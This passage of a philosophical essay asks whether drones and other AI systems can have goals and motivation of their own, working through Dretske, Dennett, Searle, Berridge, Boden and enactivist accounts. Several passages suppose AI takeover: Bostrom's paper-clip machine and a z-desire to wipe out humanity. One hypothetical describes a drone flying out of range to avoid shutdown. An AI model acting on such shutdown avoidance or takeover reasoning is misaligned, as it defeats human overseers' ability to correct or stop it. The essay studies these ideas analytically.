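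Hilary Putnam's answer from 1964 is more relevant. He discussed the complaints that when a robot tells a joke we are really enjoying its programmer's wit, and that a robot has no character of its own because someone could reprogram it at any time. Putnam objected that these arguments rely only on robots being artefacts whose behaviour someone designed in advance, which happens not to be true of us. If we discovered tomorrow that superintelligent creators had made us and had foreseen everything we would ever say, the arguments would imply that we had never been conscious. The woman who gets up for a glass of water would surely still want it if she learned that somebody had designed her to get thirsty.

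### What triggers a turn and what set it up

Fred Dretske (2004) offers a more specific reason to think that origins matter. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, he distinguishes two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* is an event that regularly comes before an effect, and a *structuring cause* is whatever made that event produce that effect. In his example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, but the hardware and programming are the reason one leads to the other. Likewise, the signal's move to the left triggered the homing drone's left turn, and the structuring cause is the engineer who made the drone turn left when the signal is on the left.

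Dretske held that a creature acts for its own reasons only if what its inner states indicate helps to explain how they came to control its behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates Dretske's conditions with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when this happens. It learns this partly because the state indicates red pellets, and pecking at them brings food that it likes. So we can say that the bird pecks because it "thinks" there are red pellets there.

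The homing drone's reading also controls the steering because of what it indicates, but only because an engineer knew what it indicates and had that as a reason to wire the drone accordingly. The drone never had to learn anything from the reading. The same is true of a thermostat and of one of Dretske's own examples, the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The plant must contain some state that tracks the season, but no individual plant learned to respond to it.

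The trained drone meets Dretske's conditions better than the hand-coded one does. During training, some pattern of activity in its network correlated with trucks, or perhaps with green things, and the training program connected that pattern to the steering because steering that way earned points. No engineer needed to know that the pattern existed or what it indicated. By those conditions, the trained drone has something like reasons of its own, rather than only carrying out its engineer's reasons as the hand-coded drone does.

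Dretske himself was less consistent about machines. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske declared artificial intelligence impossible because he thought that intelligence has to come from learning and that nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Yet he had written to Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, though not "at the moment of creation".

Dennett doubts that learning deserves this special status. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which removes its competitors for food. It never learned to do this and surely has no idea of the point, but Dennett thinks the behaviour still has a point for the cuckoo. Natural selection also works by trial and error, so if learning can give an inner state its meaning within one lifetime, selection should be able to do so over many generations. Dretske instead accepted that his view rules out innate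 beliefs.

Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period in which a state acquires its meaning and the period in which it can be mistaken. He questioned whether anything marks the end of learning. The trained drone more or less has such a line, because its designers freeze the network, so in this respect Dretske's theory fits the drone better than the bird.

### Learning to act for the sake of something later

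Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an influential program from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity in the program came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training linked that pattern to the answer "panda" because of the correlation. So AlexNet meets the conditions, although it doesn't seem to have any goals. Having a function isn't enough to make it an agent, since a heart also has a function and isn't an agent.

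According to Butlin, AlexNet's training takes no account of where its answers lead. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the learner's actions change the situations it meets later, and it can learn to do something now for the sake of a reward later on. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from each action. After every action it corrects the estimate in the direction of the error

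*R* + γ*Q*(next) − *Q*(now),

where *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(now) is the estimate for the action just taken, *Q*(next) is the estimate for the best action available afterwards, and γ is a discount on later rewards, say 0.9.

Suppose a player in a simple game can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the round, or fetch a key worth nothing and then open a chest worth 10. All estimates start at 0 and move by half the error each time. The first time the player fetches the key and opens the chest, the estimate for the key stays at 0, but the estimate for opening the chest rises to 5. The second time, the error for fetching the key is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. That is more than the coin's 1 point, so the player will now prefer the key, although fetching it has never earned a point directly.

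Butlin calls this kind of behaviour *instrumental*. A system is an agent, and has goals as a whole rather than just parts with functions, only if it learned its behaviour through a process sensitive to such effects.

The trained drone qualifies, because the training program scored whole flights, so a detour could get credit for a hit that it made possible. Freezing the network doesn't change this, because Butlin's account depends on how the drone's dispositions arose. (On Schroeder's theory, freezing may have ended the drone's desire.) The homing drone doesn't qualify and, more surprisingly, neither does the planning drone. It can look ahead, but its programmers supplied its predictions, so it has learned nothing. It would qualify if it had learned from its own flights what its actions lead to and how much reward they bring.

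In 2022 Butlin also denied that basic language models were agents, because they had learned only to predict the next word in existing texts, and their predictions didn't affect their later inputs. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, so the model in the language-directed drone would probably count as an agent by Butlin's standard.

Engineers could record what the trained drone does in every situation and train a second network, picture by picture, to copy it. Butlin accepts that the copy would not be an agent, even if it behaved exactly like the original. This consequence of relying on history is awkward, because the driver could not tell which was the agent by watching, and an engineer who compared the two finished networks might not be able to tell either.

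The independence that the drone gains from training is also limited, because its designers chose the rewards. Someone who believes that a purpose can't be one's own if it came from somebody else can object to the reward function instead of the target. Butlin's account doesn't answer that objection, and it isn't meant to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

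Dennett answers the objection with a story. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule until 2401. Something has to protect the capsule and supply it with energy for over 400 years. A fixed installation couldn't move out of the way if someone decided to build a motorway there, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move. You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it must compete with their robots for energy and work out when to cooperate with them. It will set itself subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission.

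Everything this robot does goes back to your wish to survive. According to the argument from assigned purpose, it has no purpose of its own and only behaves as if it were planning and deciding. But biologists explain us in much the same way. Richard Dawkins calls us survival machines, which evolved because they preserved genes, so the same argument would imply that our purposes aren't our own either.

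Dennett accepts this conclusion. He thinks our intentionality is real but derived, like that of robots and maps. In a remark that recalls Anscombe's shopper, he writes that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. On this view, there may be no fact about exactly what we mean. Dennett imagines taking a man, Jones, to a planet with animals that only trained biologists can tell from horses. When Jones sees one, does he mistakenly believe it is a horse, or correctly believe it is one of the local animals? Searle and Fodor would insist that there is an answer, even if nobody can find it. Dennett thinks there need not be one, just as there need not be one for a drinks machine that arrives in Panama by accident.

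Given this story, anyone who cites a drone's origin to deny that it has motivation needs to explain why design by engineers is relevantly different from evolution. The story doesn't prove that any drone has motivation.

The obvious objection is that natural selection has no intentions. Dennett raises this himself, and replies that selection can favour a design for one reason and not another without representing any reasons. Hearts, for example, spread because they pump blood, not because of their rhythm. But a critic can use this reply against him. The drinks machine got its purpose from people who already had purposes. If nobody had purposes before there were animals, animals had nobody to get theirs from, and the purposes of animals and people may be the first real ones.

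This is a good objection to the claim that our purposes are derived, but it does much less to show that a purpose supplied by a mind can't be one's own. Shepherds bred from the dogs that were keenest to herd, yet nobody thinks a sheepdog's keenness is any less its own than a wolf's keenness to hunt, which nobody chose. It is true that the breeders only strengthened a desire dogs already had, but then the desire is the dog's own because of something about dogs, not because it had no designer. The trained drone has a partly similar history, since people chose what to reward and a process without foresight found a network that earned the reward.

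In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers had dismissed the idea that we are survival machines, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* disputes this and argues that Dennett misunderstands how natural selection works. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober had given one reason for caution, using the example of a school that admits only children who can read. The school's entrance test explains why every child in the classroom can read, but not why any particular child can. Similarly, selection may explain why the world is full of parents who care about their children without being the source of any one parent's care. Defenders of Dennett can reply that selection, unlike an entrance test, also affects which new traits can arise over many generations.

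Another difference is that people can reject what they evolved to do, as when they use contraception or take vows of celibacy. But Dennett's robot could also abandon the sleeper, so this ability distinguishes people only from some machines, including the homing drone, the planning drone and the trained drone, which have no means of questioning their targets. The language-directed drone is a less clear case, because if news of a ceasefire led it to call off the attack, it might be rejecting a purpose or merely obeying a more recent text.

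### Could a machine change its final goal?

Autonomous weapons and self-driving cars lack autonomy in the philosophical sense, since they choose only how to carry out a purpose that someone else has fixed. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) asks whether any artificial agent could choose its own purpose.

Many writers on the future of AI, including Nick Bostrom, have thought that a rational machine would not change its final goal. Suppose the planning drone could edit its own goal and considered replacing "the truck is destroyed" with "the truck arrives safely". It would judge this change as it judges every action, by comparing the predicted result with its present goal. Since the change would make the truck's destruction less likely, the drone would reject it. The same reasoning applies to any agent that judges everything by a single final goal. Bostrom's example is a superintelligent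 machine that is told to make paper clips and continues until it has turned the whole universe into them. People do change their ultimate aims, but on this view only because evolution left us with competing impulses and no truly final goal.

Totschnig objects that an agent understands its goal in terms of its picture of the world, so the goal changes as the picture does. For example, it is unclear whether something is still a paper clip if there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. A precise technical definition doesn't avoid the problem, because scientists may abandon the theory behind it. Nobody today would know how to carry out an order to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Totschnig concludes that an AI which keeps learning will reinterpret its instructions in ways we can't foresee, and that for practical purposes this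 amounts to setting its own goal.

This is a good reason not to count on controlling such a machine, but reinterpreting a goal is not the same as choosing one. If the planning drone learned to distinguish supply trucks from ambulances, it would search for fewer vehicles but still be carrying out the officer's order.

Totschnig's other argument is that an AI with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal has no authority unless some value supports it, and would drop a goal that had no such support. This seems the weaker of the two arguments, although Totschnig calls it incontrovertible. A machine could know that people expect goals to rest on values and not be moved by that fact. On the Humean theory, believing that a goal is unjustified changes nothing unless the agent also wants its goals to be justified. Totschnig is also talking about possible future machines. A self-driving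 car can learn only about traffic, so it can't come to doubt the point of driving.

Owning a goal also probably does not depend on being able to change it. A mother who could never stop caring about her children would still be the one who cares about them. If a drone replaced its final goal at random every morning, the new goal would be no more its own than the old one.

### Does a function give a machine interests?

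The philosopher Pim Haselager suggested in 2005 that a goal can be one's own even if one didn't choose it. On his account, our goals are our own because they come from the body's continual effort to keep itself stable. We don't choose to be thirsty, for example, but water matters to us when our bodies run short of it. Robots' goals don't come from such an effort. A drone that destroys itself when it strikes is an extreme example, since reaching its goal destroys everything that kept it running.

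If a machine has no needs of this kind, its function might still give it interests. Many environmental ethicists hold that a tree has interests although it feels nothing, because its parts and processes work towards ends such as growth. The philosopher John Basl calls these *teleo interests* in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, and asks whether machines have them too. He contrasts them with *psychological* interests, which require attitudes. A creature that had the sensation we call pain, but didn't mind it, would have no psychological interest in avoiding it. Basl finds no evidence that current machines have attitudes. He concludes that even if they have teleo interests, we needn't consider these when deciding how to treat them.

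A drone's teleo interests would be strange. Dry storage would be good for the drone as water is good for a tree, because it keeps the drone in working order. But if the drone's function is to destroy a truck by crashing into it, crashing would also be in its interest, and a mechanic who kept it safe in a hangar forever would act against that interest. Some organisms also have ends that destroy them. Pacific salmon die after they spawn, and spawning is still the purpose of their journey upriver. Yet hardly anyone would say that the drone is better off for having hit the truck. An assigned function can explain where the drone flies without making it good for the drone to get there.

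## Whether motivation needs feeling, needs or life

A thirsty woman benefits from reaching the tap, but the drone doesn't benefit from reaching the truck. Searle would have said that this is because she is conscious and the drone isn't. Others attribute the difference to her needs, or to the way living things keep themselves alive. These answers can conflict, since a plant needs water but presumably feels nothing.

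### Searle's argument from consciousness

In his 2014 review, Searle accepted that behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody cares whether a computer that flies an aeroplane is conscious. But he argued that people who fear a superintelligence with malicious motives must suppose that the malice is real. Hibbard quotes Searle's next sentence: "Without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real."

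The argument rests on three claims: real motivation requires consciousness, running a program isn't enough to produce consciousness, and today's computers do nothing else that would produce it. If all three are true, today's computers have no real motivation, and people only describe them as if they did.

Searle used chess to argue that consciousness matters, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from an institute that studies the risks of AI. In his view, to play and win, Garry Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing, and of much else, such as a knight's threat to his queen. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, was conscious of nothing, so Searle denied that it literally played. But people also act on motives they aren't attending to. A driver deep in conversation brakes for a red light because he wants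 to avoid a crash, and he may not notice that he has braked.

Searle's case against programs goes back to his Chinese room argument of 1980. He imagined sitting in a room and using an English rulebook to choose which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that came in. His answers could be perfect even though he understood no Chinese. We can similarly replace the planning drone's processor with a clerk. The clerk receives rows of numbers, follows the drone's program with pencil and paper, and sends out other numbers that steer the aircraft. He need not know that the numbers concern a truck, or want anything to happen to it.

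So following the program doesn't give the clerk a desire to destroy the truck. The usual reply is that the clerk is only one part of the system, and that no single brain cell wants water either. Searle answered that he could memorise the whole rulebook and still not understand Chinese. The reply about the whole system seems fairly strong for desire. By Smith's definition, the clerk, the program and the records together desire the truck's destruction if the program's predictions count as beliefs, even though the clerk alone doesn't.

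Another objection is that consciousness arises once information processing becomes complex enough. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, replies that a mouse can feel fear and desire while a MacBook can't, which suggests that consciousness is different from what laptops do. This reply assumes that a laptop's processing is at least as complex as a mouse's in the ways that matter, and nobody knows whether it is.

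In an earlier letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle denied that being made of transistors prevents a computer from being conscious. He held that certain processes in brains cause consciousness, and that any other system with the relevant causal powers could be conscious too. Those processes are still largely unknown, so we can't say what engineers would have to add to a drone.

The phrase "the eye of the observer" comes from a more radical argument by Searle. COVE's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)* summarises his example, in which a computer that adds 2 and 2 and shows 4 has only changed its electrical state, and a person has to read the result as a sum. Preston explains that Searle concluded nothing is a computer unless someone assigns it that role, so computation can't give a machine thoughts of its own. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (Endicott,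 2020) quotes his claim that a program's symbols "do not even exist except in the eyes of the beholder".

If any assignment of symbols to physical states were as good as any other, we could describe a brick wall as running the planning drone's program. Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could prevent this. According to White, Searle suggested requiring a causal structure that determines what the machine would have done in other circumstances, but he still held that the symbols depend on an observer.

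If having a goal requires a stored structure that directs behavior, much of the planning drone's goal doesn't depend on us. Even if the stored pattern means "destroyed" only to people, it directs the flight whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle can still deny that the pattern is about a truck, which is his real disagreement with Dennett.

### Danger without malice

Hibbard thought Searle had things backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. Google has worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, but not because it expects malice from them. The dangers Hibbard expected from more intelligent machines don't require malice either. For example, a machine might change the people whose approval it is supposed to earn, or its owners might neglect safety because they are competing with other owners. MIRI adds a 2012 case in which faulty trading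 software cost Knight Capital 440 million dollars in 45 minutes.

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström provisionally accepts Searle's Chinese room argument and calls whatever functions as a desire in an unconscious machine a *z-desire* ("z" for "zombie"). A chess program adjusts the values it assigns to positions by playing many fast games against itself. It may learn to assign high values to certain positions with both rooks on the c-file, and will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. It makes the same moves whether we call this a desire or a z-desire. Häggström argues that Bostrom's paper-clip machine could form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in the same way, if it worked out that people would try to stop it.

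Searle's critics are right that his conclusion about safety doesn't follow from his claim about minds, because Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious. MIRI points out that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, and that Searle's review doesn't mention this.

But the critics don't show that such machines have real motives. Hibbard calls the matter irrelevant, and Häggström sets it aside with his "z". They are partly answering a different question from Searle's. If the truck driver wants to know whether the drone will follow him, the "z" makes no difference. But if he asks whether the drone hates him, or whether it would be cruel to shoot it down, he is asking Searle's question, and evidence about where the drone will fly next isn't enough to answer it.

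### Wanting without liking

Motivation without feeling would count against Searle's first claim. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have spent decades separating the pull of a reward from the pleasure of getting it, which usually go together. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall that when this work began in the 1980s, most researchers thought dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, caused pleasure. Berridge's team tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats, like apes and human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so an experimenter can judge how much a rat likes a taste without waiting for it to seek food.

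To the team's surprise, drugs that block dopamine didn't reduce the lip-licking. The researchers then used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two regions of the brain. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they showed the usual signs of liking it. They could also learn to dislike the taste, and then they gaped at it. When the researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued and ate more food but didn't show more signs of liking it. People with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, likewise gave milkshakes normal ratings even when they were apathetic about them.

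Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting" rather than liking. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he keeps the quotation marks to distinguish this pull from a thought-out desire, such as the desire to finish a degree.

The rats without dopamine seem to have lost motivation but kept pleasure, which is a problem for the view that a disposition to feel pleasure is enough for desire. They don't show that motivation can exist without pleasure. The stimulated rats come closer to showing this, but they still liked the food as much as before.

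An experiment with pain provides better evidence. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used laser light to activate cells in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, when rats encountered a rod that gave painful shocks. The rats kept going back to the rod and shocking themselves. *Wanting what hurts*, a follow-up, discusses rats that were attracted to the rod even though they would not work for the laser alone, which suggests that they were not drawn to the rod just because the laser felt good.

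Rats can't tell us what they feel, so the most direct evidence comes from people. In a study by the addiction researcher Marian Fischman, which Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. One day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine so low that it had no noticeable effect, even on the heart. The users said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they thought was a placebo, but not for a real placebo.

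Unconscious influences also affect more ordinary wants. Berridge describes an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and offered more money for it, while those shown angry faces poured, drank and offered less. Neither group reported any change in mood. The faces had this effect only on people who were already thirsty.

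Some scientists interpret such findings differently. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls the dissociation "apparent". In his theory, the same reward explains both why an animal works for something and what it feels on getting it, so evolution has to specify each goal only once. That may be how the system normally works, but it doesn't explain why the cocaine users pressed one button more than the other. Joseph LeDoux, another neuroscientist, holds that an emotion is always a conscious feeling, and he assumes that animals' defensive reactions are unconscious until someone proves otherwise. But this is a claim about emotion, and if the rats felt nothing, as his view would suggest, they would be an even clearer case of motivation without feeling.

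The cocaine study seems to show motivation without felt pleasure, and even without a conscious desire for the thing chosen. So we can't infer that a drone has no motivation just because it enjoys nothing. But the study doesn't show that a machine that has never felt anything can be motivated, because all of Fischman's subjects were conscious people who knew what cocaine feels like. Searle accepted unconscious mental states, but only of a kind that could become conscious. The pull of an unnoticeable dose might qualify, since a larger dose would have produced an urge the users could feel, whereas a stronger signal would not produce a felt urge in the homing drone.

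### Boden on needs

The British philosopher of AI Margaret Boden also denied that computers have feelings. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her as saying that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling". She gave another argument, based on needs, in *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018* (2018). She argued that we care about things because we have needs, and that we adopt goals only in relation to those needs. Computers, she said, have no needs "and, therefore, no real goals either".

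In the essay based on this lecture, Boden imagined a man queuing for a loaf of rye bread. He may be hungry, or he may want to impress a guest with cucumber sandwiches, test the loaf for poison, or get into *The Guinness Book of Records* by eating fifty loaves. To understand what he is doing, we have to trace his goal back to something that matters to him, such as food, esteem or safety. We can trace the planning drone's goal of reaching the bridge back to its goal concerning the truck, but to explain that goal we have to turn to the officer. In *Robot says*, Boden described AI systems as things "for which nothing matters".

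Rhys Taylor (2018), in *AI : lack of goals is a symptom of the problem*, quotes much of this essay and objects that a machine does need things, even if it doesn't want them. The drone can't fly without electricity. Boden would answer that only systems that exist autonomously, by which she meant living organisms, have needs. On her view, the officer needs the drone's battery to be charged, but the drone needs nothing. Taylor asks why only organisms should count if we are machines too, and the passages he quotes don't really answer that question. In any case, having needs isn't enough for caring, because a tomato plant needs water and presumably doesn't care.

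Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) make a similar objection in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*. They argue that a bacterium needs to survive, yet everything it does follows from its state and the forces acting on it, just as everything a program does follows from its state and its instructions. If following rules prevents programs from having concerns, it should prevent bacteria from having them too.

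Botelho and colleagues also built a program that starts with no notion of its own goals. It observes its own actions, infers which goals they would serve, and learns what they require and achieve. It can then explain a past action by what the action contributed to those goals. They call the result a *cold* concern, meaning information about what is important to the system without any sensation, and they don't claim to have produced felt concerns. A language-directed drone could keep a similar record of what helps and hinders its mission. But Botelho and colleagues acknowledge that a system may attribute goals to itself when it has none, so such a record wouldn't prove that anything mattered to the drone.

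Boden's argument led her to conclude that robots won't take over, partly because they won't want to. But Boden (2018) also says, in *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, that machines trying to solve our problems "might come up with solutions which don't suit us". Her point is close to that of Searle's critics, and it doesn't require the machines to need anything.

### A drone that guards its battery

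Enactive theorists, who explain minds through the activity of living bodies, try to show why a plant's need for water is the plant's own. In *Why artificial "agents" are not (and won't be) proper agents*, Jaeger (2023) argues that living systems, unlike algorithms, can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explain how self-maintenance could create a standard of success. The heart has the function of pumping blood because the liver, lungs and other organs need it to keep going, and it needs them. No designer has to assign this function. If the heart fails, the animal itself dies and decays, which is more than a loss of usefulness to somebody.

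Suppose that the homing drone monitors its battery and flies to a charging station whenever the charge falls below 20 per cent. The motors, processor and sensors depend on the battery for power, and the battery depends on them to get it to the charger. This mutual dependence makes the drone resemble an organism in one respect, but it covers only energy. The drone doesn't build or repair its rotors, processor or battery. It can also sit in a field with an empty battery for a year and work again once someone charges it, whereas an animal can't be revived long after its body stops working. This contrast isn't perfectly sharp, because seeds and bacterial spores can lie dormant for years. Still, an enactive theorist would probably say that the drone imitates one need without having the organisation that makes needs possible.

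The drone's reason for guarding its battery matters too. The planning drone would do it without a special rule, because it can predict that a drone with an empty battery will destroy no trucks. But if it had only enough charge to reach either the charger or the truck, and no other chance to destroy the truck, it would attack. In a comment that MIRI quotes, the AI researcher Stuart Russell made the general point that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence in order to succeed at its task, not for its own sake. Enactive theorists think the reverse is true of organisms, whose particular goals ultimately serve to keep them alive.

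Self-maintenance can't explain why an expendable drone strikes, since the strike destroys it. But this alone doesn't show that the drone lacks a real goal, because organisms also sometimes pursue goals that destroy them. An enactive theorist can say that a honeybee's fatal sting helps maintain the hive, but that doesn't obviously explain why people sometimes die for strangers.

Barandiaran and Rama's account of motivation doesn't depend on the body's survival. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which guides the water while the water carves it deeper. A single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but many habits that depend on one another form an identity with its own conditions for continuing, which may differ from the body's. For example, a smoker's habits can persist while they ruin his lungs. Someone who dies for a cause may be acting on commitments he couldn't give up and still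 be himself.

The expendable drone has nothing of this kind to protect. If it flies by a fixed policy, it could take the same route on a hundred practice flights without becoming more likely to take it again. A reusable drone that kept learning in flight could acquire something more like habits.

Barandiaran and Rama also list minimal requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The system has to start an action in relation to the goal, compensate for disturbances, and end the action in a meaningful way, whether by registering success and moving on, by persisting, or by giving up coherently. A drone that explodes on contact can't register its success because the explosion destroys it, so it could at most give up a hopeless chase.

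None of this depends on carbon chemistry. Hossaini thinks biological-style agency could emerge in digital systems without high intelligence, as it did in bacteria and slime moulds long before brains existed. He says current systems pursue only the goals someone assigns them.

### A torpedo in a field of sound

The biologist Daniel McShea thinks it is a mistake to divide the world into living things that have goals and non-living things that don't. According to his *field theory*, a small thing is goal-directed when a larger field that contains it directs it. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) gives the example of a homing torpedo, which follows the sound field around a ship. The torpedo has plasticity because it can start anywhere in the field, and persistence because the sound can guide it back if a current pushes it aside. Similarly, a dung beetle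 uses the Milky Way to keep to a straight line as it rolls its ball away from the dung pile.

Part of what directs the homing drone is therefore outside it, which explains why the drone is lost when the signal stops. But the sound field can't direct the drone by itself, since a log in the same field wouldn't follow the ship. McShea and Babcock accept this, and say that a sunflower needs both the sun and internal mechanisms to turn its head.

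McShea extends the theory to people, but calls this speculative in *Recent Research*. In people, the small things are thoughts and actions, and the larger fields that direct them are wants, preferences and cares. The woman's thirst would be a field in her brain within which her thoughts about glasses and taps come and go. McShea notes that this agrees with Hume, who held that reason alone cannot move anyone to act.

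In *Machine wanting*, McShea (2013) applied a similar idea to computers. He argued that wants are physical things or events, not propositions, and so "no chain of pure logic can conclude with a want, preference, or care". If the officer knows that the truck carries fuel and that the enemy needs fuel, he can infer that destroying the truck would hurt the enemy, but no further inference will make him want to destroy it. A machine that only did logic would therefore never want anything.

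McShea is right about inferences, but his point, like Robin Hill's about programs on paper, doesn't settle anything about a drone in flight, and it leaves open which physical arrangements would be wants. His own answer is a nested arrangement, in which a field surrounds whatever it directs. He allows that the nesting could be virtual, so an ordinary computer might simulate behaviour driven by wants, but he suspects that goal direction works better with physical nesting and may require new hardware. The planning drone's goal could count as a virtual field if it influenced every step of the search as the sound influences the torpedo. Searle would point out that a simulated want may not be a want, just as a simulated storm isn't wet.

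### Parts that care

For most of his career, Dennett held that intelligence can be built from less intelligent parts. Philosophers call such parts *homunculi*, or little people. Each does a simpler job than the whole, and a switch can do the simplest jobs. In 2017 he suggested that the parts of a real mind must themselves care, which adds the requirement that complex desires consist of simpler ones. The talk *Desire homuncularism* develops this suggestion.

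If every desire needs smaller desires, there has to be something at the bottom. The talk draws here on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who looked for the simplest purposes in pairs of processes that keep each other going. Each process would soon use up its source of energy on its own, but together they slow each other down and last longer. For example, a chemical reaction might produce the material for a capsule that keeps the reaction's ingredients from drifting apart. Living things would then be many layers of such arrangements, all kept up by the work of their parts.

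It is doubtful whether the reaction and the capsule care about anything, even slightly. And if intelligence can come from parts that have none, defenders of desire homuncularism have to explain why caring can't come from parts that don't care. The talk's answer is that when a system's goals are built from parts that care, as the volunteer club's are, the goals are better integrated and the system is harder to fool. But a system that is easy to fool could still have a goal.

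The view does explain one common reaction to language models well. The talk borrows the philosopher Keith Frankish's phrase "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means relating to wanting and striving. This seems to describe the language-directed drone well. Its model may contain more information about trucks, supply lines and ceasefires than the officer has, but no part of the drone would be worse off if the truck got away.

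The speaker concedes, with "surprise and chagrin", that there may be some truth in the intuition that AIs have no minds because they are "just programmed" and "not alive". But having a mind depends on how a system's parts work together, and nothing in principle stops engineers from building a non-biological system of the right kind.

They would have a reason not to. According to the talk, a machine that is indifferent to its goals is more like a tool and easier to shut down safely, while one with something at stake is more likely to fight for its goals. Russell's point suggests that indifference offers less protection than it seems to. If the planning drone predicted that the officer was about to switch it off and that the truck would then escape, its search would favour flying out of range, even though no part of it cared what happened.

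## What "goal" means for a trained system

An engineer who wants to know what the planning drone is after can read its stored goal. The trained drone has no such line to read, and people who talk about trained systems use the word "goal" for four different things:

- what the makers want the system to achieve
- the reward function, which scores its behaviour in training
- whatever the finished policy in fact steers towards
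- the instruction that a user gives the system, if it takes instructions

The makers' aim exists in people's minds, and the reward function is a formula in a training program. What a policy steers towards is a fact about what the system would do in various circumstances, and an instruction is usually a piece of text. These four things are easy to confuse because all of them may concern trucks.

The *reward hypothesis*, a common assumption in reinforcement learning, encourages the confusion. It holds that we can think of every goal as maximizing a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the field's dogmas. Even if the hypothesis is true, it only concerns how to express a goal, and doesn't imply that a system trained with a certain reward function will pursue the goal that the function expresses.

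### Swift, a racing drone

A civilian drone shows how much the four can differ. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, which raced against three human champions. The drones had to fly through seven square gates in order, and the first to complete three laps won. Swift won 15 of 25 races.

Its makers wanted it to win races, but the reward function didn't mention winning. At each step of a simulated flight, the training program calculated

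*r* = *r*(progress) + *r*(perception) + *r*(commands) − *r*(crash).

The progress term rewarded the drone in proportion to how much closer it had come to the centre of the next gate since the last step, and deducted points if it had moved away. The perception term rewarded the drone for pointing its camera at the next gate, and the command term favoured smooth steering. If the drone hit a gate or left the permitted space, the crash term deducted 5 points and the flight ended. Simulated flights ran for 1,500 steps, so a faster drone could earn more progress points per flight.

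Kaufmann and colleagues trained a policy network, which chose the commands, together with a value network, which judged those choices. After training, they put only the policy network on the drone. It computes each new command from the drone's estimated position, speed and orientation, the previous command, and the positions of the next gate's four corners. Nothing on board calculates the reward or estimates future reward, so deleting the reward function before the race would not have changed how Swift flew.

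Swift lost some races because its policy steers towards something different from its makers' aim. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift does not take its opponent into account and always flies for the fastest expected time. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the other drone. The crash term covered gates and the edge of the permitted space, but not other drones.

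You also can't predict the policy's behaviour from any single term of the reward. Swift earned points for pointing its camera at the next gate, yet the human pilots turned towards the next gate earlier than Swift did. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift learned to fly some manoeuvres using other cues, such as its inertial sensors. This isn't a fault, because the terms compete and a policy can give up some points for camera direction to gain more for progress.

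Swift takes no instructions in words. The nearest thing to an instruction is the map of the track, which determines which gate comes next.

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi and also beat human champions, using a single camera and a network that commanded the motors directly. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) describes drones that trained against each other with a reward for winning and learned to overtake and block. A reward for winning is closer to what the makers of a racing drone want, and a policy trained this way has to take account of its opponent, but it still flies without the reward function on board.

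### The coin at the end of the level

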